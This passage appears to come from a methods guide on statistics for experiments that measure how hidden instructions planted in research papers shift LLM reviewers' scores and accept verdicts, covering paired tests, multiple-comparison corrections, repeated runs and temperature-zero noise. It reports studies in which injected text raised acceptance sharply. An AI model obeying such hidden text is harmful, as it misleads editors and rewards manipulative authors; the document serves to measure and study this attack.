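McNemar's test uses only the 42 flips. If the instruction has no effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the number of flips to acceptance behaves like the number of heads in 42 coin tosses. A split as uneven as 30 to 12 has a two-sided probability of 0.008. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in LLM answers, gives the usual approximation:

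χ² = (|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 6.88

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.009.

The ordinary chi-squared test compares 110 out of 200 with 128 out of 200 as if they came from 400 different papers, and gives a p-value of 0.07. It doesn't use the fact that 158 papers kept their verdict. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 pairwise model comparisons on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test questions as McNemar's test to detect the same gap.

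McNemar's test has several versions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer than 25 flips and the approximation otherwise, while *Spark-LLM-Eval* switches at ten flips. The approximation is unnecessary on a modern computer, and it can change a conclusion. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The approximation without the correction of one gave p = 0.049, and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

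The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be, because the number of flips can take only whole values. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value for the 200 papers from 0.008 to 0.005. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact test had a false-positive rate of 1.0%, against a target of 5%, and detected 28.4% of real differences. The mid-p version had a false-positive rate of 1.9% and detected 33.2% of real differences, and Arawjo recommends it. The sign test and the permutation test gave the same results as the exact McNemar test, because all three are the same calculation when every score is zero or one.

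Unchanged verdicts don't affect the p-value, just as dropped zeros don't in the signed-rank test. Thirty flips one way and 12 the other among 20,000 papers would give the same p-value of 0.008, but the acceptance rate would rise by only 0.09 percentage points instead of 9.

### Three or more verdicts

Reviewers often ask for more than a yes or a no. Below, the same 200 papers receive one of three verdicts.

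| | Reject, injected | Revise, injected | Accept, injected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, clean | 25 | 14 | 5 | 44 |
| Revise, clean | 6 | 15 | 25 | 46 |
| Accept, clean | 4 | 8 | 98 | 110 |
| Total | 35 | 37 | 128 | 200 |

Bowker's test compares each move with its reverse. Fourteen papers went from reject to revise and 6 went back, 5 went from reject to accept and 4 back, and 25 went from revise to accept and 8 back. The test applies the uncorrected McNemar formula to each pair of numbers and adds the results:

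(14 − 6)²/20 + (5 − 4)²/9 + (25 − 8)²/33 = 12.07

Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each pair of verdicts, this sum gives p = 0.007. Most of the sum comes from moves between revise and accept.

The Stuart–Maxwell test instead compares the table's row totals with its column totals. Rejections fell from 44 to 35 and revisions from 46 to 37, while acceptances rose from 110 to 128. The test combines these changes, allowing for the fact that a paper leaving one verdict must join another, and gives p = 0.013.

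The tests can give opposite results. In the earlier example of 600 papers that moved in a circle between the scores 5, 6 and 8, every score was as common after the instruction as before, so the Stuart–Maxwell test gives a p-value of 1. Bowker's test gives a p-value close to 0, because no papers moved in the opposite direction. If an instruction had no effect, each move would be as likely as its reverse, so Bowker's test is the better choice for detecting any effect. The Stuart–Maxwell test suits an editor who wants to know whether the overall mix of verdicts changed.

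Neither test uses the order of the verdicts. A sign test on the same table counts 44 papers that moved up and 18 that moved down, and its p-value is below 0.002. It is more sensitive here because it tests only for an overall shift up or down, while the other tests spread their power over several patterns. Bowker's approximation also becomes unreliable when a move and its reverse are both rare, like the 5 and 4 here. Randomly swapping the two verdicts for each paper gives a p-value without the approximation.

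### Several versions of each document

Some experiments score more than two versions of each document. Theocharopoulos and colleagues had five.

Friedman's test ranks the versions within each document and checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With N documents, k versions and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, *MARS* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

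Suppose 20 papers have average ranks of 1.4 for the clean version, 1.7 for the sham and 2.9 for the injected one, where a higher rank means a higher score. The Friedman statistic is 20 × (13.26 − 12), or 25.2, and p is below 0.0001. LLMs often give the same score to different versions of a paper, and these ties make the formula's result too small unless the software corrects for them.

With only two versions, Friedman's test is equivalent to the sign test, so it also ignores how far scores moved. The usual alternative, repeated-measures analysis of variance, uses the size of the changes, but Demšar objects that it assumes the differences have the same variance for every pair of versions. Experiments on hidden text are likely to break that assumption, since sham and clean scores may barely differ while the effects of a real instruction vary widely. A linear mixed model can allow for unequal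 variances, but the analyst has to specify them.

Friedman's test doesn't show which versions differ. A common follow-up is the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise against it because the result for two versions depends on which others were in the experiment. In one example, two programs each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a direct comparison gives p = 1. When three more programs join the ranking, the difference between the original two becomes significant under the Nemenyi-style test. In another example, adding three much better programs cuts the chance of detecting a real difference from 94% to under 5%. In an experiment on hidden text, the result for the English instruction could similarly depend on whether the researchers also tried Arabic.

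They recommend ordinary paired tests, such as the signed-rank or sign test, with a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, ten independent tests of instructions that do nothing would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time.

Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four instructions, each compared with the clean version, give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only 0.004 and 0.015 are significant. The older Bonferroni correction uses 0.0125 for all four tests, so only 0.004 would be significant.

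The number of tests depends on the question. Five versions form ten possible pairs, but only four pairs include the clean version. Demšar points out that comparing each condition only with the baseline gives much more power than comparing all conditions with one another. The correction for multiple comparisons must still cover every test the researchers ran, including those they left out of the paper.

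Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, illustrates this with nine models ranked by their accuracy on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Only the eight gaps between neighbours were of interest, but the correction covered all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps were not significant. The other five each had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times the smallest p-value that a permutation test with 9,999 random patterns can give (0.0001), so the true values are probably lower.

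More elaborate corrections improve little on Holm's method. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, Holm's method distinguished the best condition from all the others 39.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the correlation between tests, and 31.9% for Friedman's test followed by Nemenyi's.

A broad search may call for a standard that tolerates some false positives. Sahoo and colleagues tested 15 texts on 13 models, and about ten of the 195 combinations would be significant at 0.05 even if no text had any effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to a list of main tests and labelled the remaining analyses exploratory.

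### Repeated runs

When a model scores each version several times, the simplest analysis is to average the runs for each document and version, subtract one version's average from the other's, and apply a paired test. The sample size is still the number of documents. Miller notes that calculating a standard error from all the pooled answers is wrong, because answers to the same question are not independent.

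Testing each document separately and counting those with a significant change can miss a consistent effect. Demšar raises this objection to a similar practice, counting significant wins across data sets. If one program beats another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly on any single one, the count of significant wins is zero, but nobody would put the result down to luck.

The document-level bootstrap keeps all the runs. It randomly draws as many documents as the original sample contains, with replacement, takes every run of both versions of each one, and calculates the measure of interest. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual runs instead of documents would make the interval too narrow.

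Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean with many documents, and Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100. In Arawjo's simulations of paired accept or reject data, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 62.9% of the time with 15 items and 88.6% with 100. The bootstrap is most useful for measures that have no simple formula, such as the share of initially accepted papers that lost acceptance, where both the numerator and the denominator vary from sample to sample.

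A mixed model analyses every run and estimates run-to-run noise separately from differences between documents. Many researchers give each document its own starting level (a random intercept) but assume that the instruction has the same effect on all of them. This can make the standard error too small, a problem that averaging avoids. For example, with 50 documents, ten runs of each version, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and an effect that varies between documents with a standard deviation of 1, the correct standard error of the mean effect is about 0.145. A model with only random intercepts would give about 0.045, because it treats repeated runs on the same documents as evidence about untested documents. Adding a random slope, which lets the effect vary by document, corrects this.

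*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists assess reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. In one comparison of accuracy between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2, the p-value was 0.046 when the analysis used one figure per paper and below 0.001 in a mixed model of individual review comments. The study attributes the lower p-value to the mixed model's greater statistical power. But the mixed model has a random intercept for each paper and no random slope, so it assumes that the gap between the reviewers is the same for every paper, and some of the drop in the p-value may come from that assumption.

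### What evaluation software offers

An analyst's choice of test often depends on what the software includes. The evalci library for Python runs the sign-flip test (using every sign pattern for up to 12 items), a bootstrap test and McNemar's test, each with a bootstrap confidence interval for the mean difference. It also has Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections and a bootstrap that keeps repeated runs together. Chandrahas does not describe a signed-rank test, ordinal model or mixed model.

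Arawjo's package, evalstats, uses the signed-rank test for numerical scores and McNemar's mid-p for binary ones. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no result for the ten-paper example, for which evalci would report 0.0625. Arawjo also warns against testing raw LLM scores that stand in for human judgments. That warning would apply to anyone who took a rise in the model's scores as evidence of better papers, but not to an experiment whose subject is the scores themselves.

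*Spark-LLM-Eval* recommends the signed-rank test for ordinal scores. For continuous scores, it checks whether the data follow a bell curve to help users choose between the signed-rank test and the t-test. Demšar explains that such checks rarely detect a departure from the bell curve in small samples, where the shape of the distribution matters most.

### Rank tests, estimates and models

In a 2006 paper, Demšar argued for rank tests in machine learning. He compared programs on collections of data sets, usually fewer than 30, and gave three reasons to avoid the t-test. First, a two-point gain on an easy data set may not be comparable with the same gain on a hard one. Second, the samples are too small to rely on the normal approximation or to check it. Third, a few extreme results can dominate the mean.

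These reasons are weaker for experiments on hidden text. The scores all come from one model and one scale, although the steps on that scale may be unequal, and several studies have hundreds of documents. Extreme results may also be the effect researchers are looking for, as with the few large rises that Gemini 1.5 Flash apparently gave. The methods also do not often disagree. Demšar reports an old comparison in which Friedman's test and analysis of variance disagreed about significance on only six of 56 problems.

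Ten years later, Demšar co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which argues for abandoning significance tests. It objects that a p-value doesn't give the probability that one program is better than another, which is what researchers want to know. It also argues that the null hypothesis of no difference is almost always false, so a test with enough data will always reject it. In one example, two programs differed by less than one percentage point, too little to matter, but the p-value was 0.077 with 15 measurements and 0.048 with 100. The same argument applies to hidden text, since adding any words to a document probably changes the model's probabilities slightly.

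They propose Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions to give the probability that an effect is large enough to matter. One of these is a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, so they object to p-values, not to ranks. Miller also favours estimates, but with ordinary standard errors and confidence intervals. Syiem and Velloso, like Liddell and Kruschke, object instead that a mean of ordinal scores may not measure anything, even with a correctly calculated confidence interval. Their solution requires assumptions about an underlying scale that nobody can observe.

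Demšar also says in the earlier paper that the choice of test should depend on what the researcher intends to measure. An editor worried about a few weak papers receiving very high scores would measure the mean or the share of scores above a threshold. For someone who wants to know whether a typical paper benefits, the sign test and the share of papers whose scores rose are more suitable. Researchers need to decide what to measure before they see the scores, because the p-value depends on the test. For the ten papers above, the paired tests alone give p-values from 0.032 to 0.125.

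## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the noise?

Many experimenters set the temperature to zero and score each version once, but identical requests often still get different answers, so a score difference may not come from the inserted text. In theory, greedy decoding prevents this because it always takes the most probable token. Even when repeated requests get the same answer, a greedy score can badly misstate how far the instruction moved the model's assessment.

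### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers round the numbers from which they calculate each token's probability. Many models run in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves it at 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

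The order changes because providers process many users' requests together, in batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the routines that run on graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, and the same request can share a batch with different requests each time. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request joins. The variation is often attributed to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, an explanation that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls incomplete, citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab's post, which Willison quotes, adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem with batches. Some models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, or "experts", and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other requests in the batch can affect which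 experts a token uses.

Rounding changes a greedy choice only when two tokens nearly tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) checked whether 32,640 token choices by a very small open model changed when it processed each text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. Batching changed 62 choices, all among the 4.3% where the top two tokens were closest. Processing the texts alone a second time changed none.

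A rate of 0.2% per token can matter because one changed word can change the rest of a review. If each token changed independently at that rate, a 500-word review would contain at least one change about 63% of the time, even at one token per word. In the same study, 53.8% of written solutions to school maths problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Most such differences needn't affect a final score, but some will.

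Checking only a few documents can miss this noise. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed more than half of the calculations for 256-token texts but none for 512-token texts, because of how the software divided the work. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the model was deterministic.

Hidden model updates are another cause, and no decoding setting prevents them. *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that some model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different model. In all five pairs of older and newer models the study compared, average essay scores differed, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. These were openly different versions, but a silent switch could shift scores too. To detect one, the study scored the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection. In a separate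 test of this method, rescoring 20 essays was enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts.

### How much noise remains

In an early measurement, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. A seed makes random draws repeatable but has no effect on rounding. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half the questions, and never wrote the same full response all ten times. When they ran a small Llama model on their own computers without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic.

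Newer measurements still show noise at temperature zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, 65.2% of students got the same total every time, and no total varied by more than a point. With GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, only 13.0% got the same total every time, and totals varied by up to 5 points. The models differ in more than temperature, so temperature alone may not explain the gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* ran the same 11 models at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. The lower setting removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between reruns, depending on the model, and only one model became fully deterministic. Average scores changed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

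Sampling does not always add much noise, either. In *ListQA* (2026), an open OpenAI model scored 9,045 answers from each of three other models. It scored each answer five times at temperature 0.7, and 86% to 90% of answers got the same score every time. In *ScienceArena* (2026), six judges marked the same olympiad answers three times, and the marks agreed exactly on 90% to 97% of items.

As in Yorke's reruns, a stable average can hide changes in individual results. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the step where an AI agent failed, ran Claude Opus 5 twice on 126 cases. Its accuracy was 45.2% both times, yet it chose a different step in nine cases. GPT-6 Astra's two runs differed in six cases. Small models can change many more of their answers while their accuracy stays stable. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama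 3 8B the same questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The standard deviation of its accuracy was half a percentage point, but it gave the same answer at least nine of the ten times on only a quarter of the questions.

### Making the output deterministic

The remaining noise can be removed, but doing so slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs but cut the number of requests a server could handle by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced that loss to about 34%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that programs for running models have begun to adopt these routines. LLM-42 instead keeps the fast calculation, checks its tokens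 against a deterministic one, and goes back when they disagree.

Higher precision also reduces the noise. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on two types of GPU, with different numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. Across these set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no changed tokens in 32-bit arithmetic, and reported that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

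These options are for people who run the model themselves, and they guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software. Customers of commercial services usually have to accept the provider's set-up, and some providers no longer offer the temperature setting. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) did not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini because OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models don't support it. Anthropic's documentation tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the temperature, and some values return an error.

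### Repeating a deterministic run

If the experimenter does achieve perfect determinism, scoring the clean version ten times gives the same number ten times, with a standard deviation of zero. This doesn't mean that the model strongly favours that score. A model that gives a 7 a 51% chance and a model that gives it a 99% chance both print a 7 every time, so repeating the run adds no information about those probabilities.

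Greedy scores can therefore be wrong about which of two instructions is stronger. Consider a model that outputs only a score, which is always a 6 or a 7:

| Chance of a 7, clean | Chance of a 7, injected | Expected shift | Greedy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.3 | 0 |

The instruction in the second row has three times the effect of the one in the first, but greedy decoding shows no shift for it and a full point for the weaker one. Adding more documents of the same kind doesn't correct this. With 400 documents like the first row, greedy decoding gives a mean shift of exactly 1 with a standard error of zero, while one sampled run per version would give about 0.1 with a standard error of 0.035. With 400 documents like the second row, greedy decoding gives a shift of exactly zero, while sampling would give about 0.3.

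Real documents differ, so the errors can cancel. Suppose the clean chances of a 7 are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and the instruction adds 0.1 to each. About one document in nine then crosses 0.5, so the mean greedy shift is 0.11, close to the expected shift of 0.10. But if all the clean chances lie between 0.1 and 0.3, no document crosses 0.5 and the mean greedy shift is zero. The mean greedy shift therefore depends on both the strength of the instruction and how many documents are near the point where the most likely score changes.

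Greedy scoring also produces many ties, which become zero differences in a paired test. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Llama 3.1 8B scored pairs of answers from 1 to 9, and its most likely scores tied for 35% of the pairs. In those ties, the probability-weighted average scores still favored the better answer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. Extending the scale to 99 lowered Llama's tie rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's from 17% to 20%.

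### When the model writes a review first

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, greedy decoding may not lead to the likeliest score, because it picks the likeliest next word at each step. Suppose a review can open in three ways, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first opening leads to a 5 and the others lead to a 7. Greedy decoding always gives a 5, although 60% of sampled reviews would end in a 7 and the expected score is 6.2. If a hidden instruction changes the probabilities to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the greedy score rises from 5 to 7, while the expected score rises by only 0.12.

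*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen model solved a maths problem with greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89% of 128 sampled attempts. The choice of decoding can also reverse a comparison between models. On a set of difficult user requests, the same Qwen model beat Llama 3 8B by 23.7% to 23.5% when both used greedy decoding, but lost by 16.1% to 18.4% when both sampled.

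After writing a review, a model may also look more certain than it is. In the study of judgment distributions, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 on a 0-to-1 scale when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. The smaller figure measures only the spread of scores after the one explanation the model wrote, and leaves out the variation between explanations it could have written.

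### A reaction to any added text

If a document is near a tipping point, any small change to the input, even an extra line break, can change its greedy score. A single score difference therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of adding any text at all. Rerunning the clean document can't separate the two, because it always gives the same score. Theocharopoulos and colleagues ran their model at temperature zero on a laptop, where reruns may well have been identical, so the 37.0% of outcomes that changed under the Arabic instruction could include many that were reactions to the added text.

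The signed-rank test is also harder to justify at temperature zero. The symmetry it assumes comes from comparing two random draws, and deterministic scores are not drawn at random. Using the test then means assuming that arbitrary added text raises scores as often as it lowers them, which nobody knows in advance.

Researchers can check that assumption with sham versions that use several neutral texts. These versions also show how often added text changes a score, regardless of the text's content. If neutral texts change 30% of the greedy scores and the instruction changes 35%, most of the instruction's changes can't be attributed to its content.

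Small changes to the scoring prompt can also reveal unstable scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tested seven models at temperature zero with three altered prompts, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one paraphrased. An experiment on hidden text could score both versions of each document under every wording and average the differences. Each wording puts the tipping points in slightly different places, so the average depends less on any one of them. It also measures the hidden instruction's effect across a family of prompts instead of just one. This may be an advantage, since wording can matter a great deal. When *LLM Judges as Raters* paraphrased its English grading instructions, the ranking of models from strictest to most lenient had a correlation of only 0.56 with the original ranking.

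### Estimating the expected shift

Averaging the scores from several sampled runs of each version estimates its expected score directly. Yuan and colleagues recommend this when there is enough computing power, and suggest 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run. Even one sampled run per version gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the mean shift. Sampling also works when the model writes a review first, because each run can produce a different review.

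If the model outputs only a score, the experimenter can calculate the mean score from the token probabilities, without sampling noise, by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. For the documents in the first row of the table, this gives 6.45 for the clean version and 6.55 for the injected one, with one request each. In some models a 10 takes two tokens, so the probability of an initial "1" covers both a 1 and a 10, and the software must separate them. If the model writes a review before the score, the probabilities apply only to that review, so the experimenter has to sample several reviews and average the results.

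Many services don't provide these probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for its hosted OpenAI reasoning models lists them as unsupported, along with temperature. For such models, the practical way to estimate an expected score is to run the model repeatedly.

### The case for temperature zero

Greedy decoding still has advantages. Other researchers can check a result exactly if they have the same model, hardware and software. It also takes fewer requests than repeated sampling. Single greedy runs of two versions of 500 papers require 1,000 requests, compared with 10,000 for ten sampled runs. In the example with evenly spread documents, greedy decoding is also more precise for the same number of requests. With 400 documents, its mean shift has a standard error of about 0.016, compared with 0.030 for one sampled run per version. However, the experimenter can't tell from the greedy scores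 whether the documents are evenly spread.

The best reason to use temperature zero is that the system under study uses it. If a journal's screening software runs one greedy review per paper, a paper that moves from 6 to 7 receives the higher score, however small the change in probability. An editor who wants to know how often hidden text changes that software's decisions should measure the change in greedy scores, using the same prompt and settings. *Beyond Unit Tests* advises against grading with models that lack a low-temperature setting unless there are extra stability checks and human review, so some schools may choose greedy systems deliberately. For the same reason, sampling is better when reviewers use a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, because they can't set its temperature to zero and a greedy experiment on another model would not reproduce what they see.

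## How many runs does each document need, and what counts as the sample size?

With about 500 runs of each version, an experimenter could score 500 documents once each or 17 documents 30 times each. Scoring 500 documents gives a much more precise estimate of the mean shift, because repeated runs average out only run-to-run noise, not the differences between documents in how strongly the instruction affects them.

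### The variance of the mean difference

Suppose the experimenter scores each of n documents m times in each version and averages the runs. The difference between a document's two averages equals the instruction's effect on that document plus some leftover noise from each version. Let τ be the standard deviation of the effect between documents, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the noise in a clean and an injected run. Averaging m independent runs divides the noise variance by m, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference for one document has a variance of τ² + σ₀²/m + σ₁²/m. Averaging over n independent documents divides this by n:

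Var(mean difference) = τ²/n + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/(nm)

The number of runs, m, appears only in the second term. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between documents, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both versions, then τ² is 0.25 and the two run variances add up to 1.28.

| Documents | Runs per version | Variance from documents | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
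| 500 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 30 | 0.0147 | 0.0025 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.0625 | 0.0026 | 0.255 |

The variance from runs is almost the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. With 17 documents, the standard error would not fall below 0.121, however many times each document was run.

One run per version is therefore enough to estimate an average effect if there are many documents. The experimenter can calculate the standard error with the ordinary paired formula, without knowing τ or the run noise, because both contribute to the spread of 500 single-run differences.

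The same formula shows what a planned experiment will cost. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level detects a true shift of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. To detect a shift of 0.2 points that often, the example requires:

| Runs per version | Documents needed | Total runs, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 |
| 2 | 175 | 700 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 58 | 3,480 |

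Repeats make more sense when documents are scarce or expensive to prepare. If preparing one document costs as much as k pairs of runs, the number of runs per version that minimizes total cost for a given precision is √(k × 1.28/0.25), or about seven when k = 10.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same split for tests that compare two models. Wang calls variation from the choice of questions data noise, and variation from generating different answers to the same question prediction noise. Prediction noise was larger in most of the comparisons. In one comparison of two models during training, it was about six times as large, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. This doesn't contradict the tables above, because a published benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so repeats are often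 the only way to gain precision, while someone studying hidden text can usually find more papers. Wang's data also come only from questions with right and wrong answers, and review scores may behave differently.

On a set of coding questions, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature reduced prediction noise but increased data noise, which repeated runs can't reduce.

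### When runs pass for documents

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated runs of one document as if they were independent documents. In the example with 17 documents and thirty runs, an analyst who treats the data as 510 independent pairs gets a standard error of about 0.055 instead of 0.131. Suppose the instruction raises some documents' scores and lowers others', with an average effect of zero over all documents of that kind. The analyst would still find a significant average effect about 41% of the time. More runs increase this false positive rate, to about 78% with 300 runs per version on the same 17 documents.

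*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of LLMs in psychology, explains that repeated answers to one prompt are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. They may still be independent draws from the model's output distribution, which is why it is tempting to count each one toward the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around the number of statistically independent units.

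The sample size is the number of runs if the claim is about one particular paper, but the number of papers if it is about papers of a certain kind. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify their number of repetitions, for example with a power analysis or by checking that the results converge as runs accumulate. Convergence can mislead when the claim is about a kind of paper, because more runs on 17 documents only bring the mean closer to the average effect for those 17.

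### One paper or 144

Choi and colleagues made their four urology manuscripts from a single base paper. One had no flaws, and the others had flaws added to the methods, the results or the discussion. They compared the scores from 30 runs per condition with Welch's t-test and the acceptance rates with Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groups have the same proportion. Used this way, both tests treat each run as an independent observation.

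Their p-values, mostly below 0.001, therefore generalise to further runs of the same models on the same four manuscripts. The result for those manuscripts is hardly in doubt, because under a neutral prompt the acceptance rate went from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. But the manuscripts are all variants of one base paper, so they can't be used to estimate how much the effect varies between papers. Even with four unrelated papers whose scores all moved the same way, the lowest possible p-value from a sign test would be 0.125.

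The confidence intervals have the same limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by 2.98 points under the strict prompt, with a 95% interval of 2.95 to 3.00. The scale ends at 5, so the clean scores must have averaged about 2. A paper with a clean score of 4 could rise by at most one point, so the interval doesn't apply to papers in general. Choi and colleagues list their reliance on manuscripts from one specialty and one team as a limitation.

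Some of the standard deviations are zero. Claude 3 Haiku's clean scores had a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00, so it apparently gave both the sound manuscript and the flawed ones a 4 every time. Its injected scores had a mean of 4.99 and a standard deviation of 0.09, which is what a single 4 among 120 scores would produce if the rest were 5s. Runs after the first few added almost no information. Welch's test still works if only one group has a standard deviation of zero, but if both do, it divides by zero.

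Wanjura and colleagues used 144 papers, half by students and half by researchers. They scored each paper ten times at temperature 1 under seven conditions: a clean version, plus a short or long instruction at the beginning, middle or end. Testing many papers can show that the effect varies between them. Long instructions at the beginning or middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points on the research papers, which were much longer than the student papers. Researchers who tested only one student essay could have missed this.

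Their main chart gives each mean a 95% interval and labels most bars N = 1,440, which is 144 papers times ten runs. They don't state in their online summary whether the intervals account for the ten runs on each paper being related, which could change the widths a lot. Suppose the papers' expected scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the run-to-run noise is again 0.8. Treating the 1,440 runs as if each came from a different paper gives each mean a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value for 144 papers with ten runs each is 0.102.

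The same mistake may do little harm when comparing two bars. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between papers, the correct paired standard error is 0.051, and treating the bars as two unrelated sets of 1,440 scores gives 0.054. These are close because counting runs as papers makes the standard error too small, ignoring the pairing makes it too large, and the two errors nearly cancel here. With thirty runs per paper, the same approach would give 0.031 when the correct standard error is 0.045. Averaging each paper's ten runs and analysing the 144 differences avoids both errors.

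### Flip rates need reruns

With one run per version, noise averages out of the mean shift as the number of documents grows, but it does not average out of the flip rate. If every paper has a 30% chance of acceptance on each run and the instruction does nothing, about 42% of verdicts will still flip between versions, however many papers there are.

Rerunning the clean version measures how often verdicts change with no injection. But subtracting that rate from the flip rate between the clean and injected versions can understate the instruction's effect if the instruction makes verdicts more stable. Suppose the instruction raises every paper's chance of acceptance from 80% to 100%. Then 20% of papers flip between versions, but 32% flip when the model scores the clean version twice. The subtraction gives −12 points, even though every paper with the instruction is accepted.

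Rerunning the injected version as well solves the problem. If a document's chance of acceptance is p when clean and q when injected, then

flip rate between versions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average of the two rerun flip rates = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and the first minus the second is (q − p)². In the example, the rerun rates are 32% and 0%, which average 16%. The excess is 20% − 16%, or 4%, and the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, the true change in the chance of acceptance.

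Over many documents, the excess is the average of (q − p)². A square is never negative, so documents that the instruction helps can't cancel out those it hurts. This makes the excess the right measure for results like the Arabic one in Theocharopoulos and colleagues' experiment, where many outcomes changed but the mean did not. But squaring shrinks small effects. A change of 20 percentage points in every paper's chance of acceptance produces only 4 percentage points of excess flips, which is hard to distinguish from zero with a few hundred papers.

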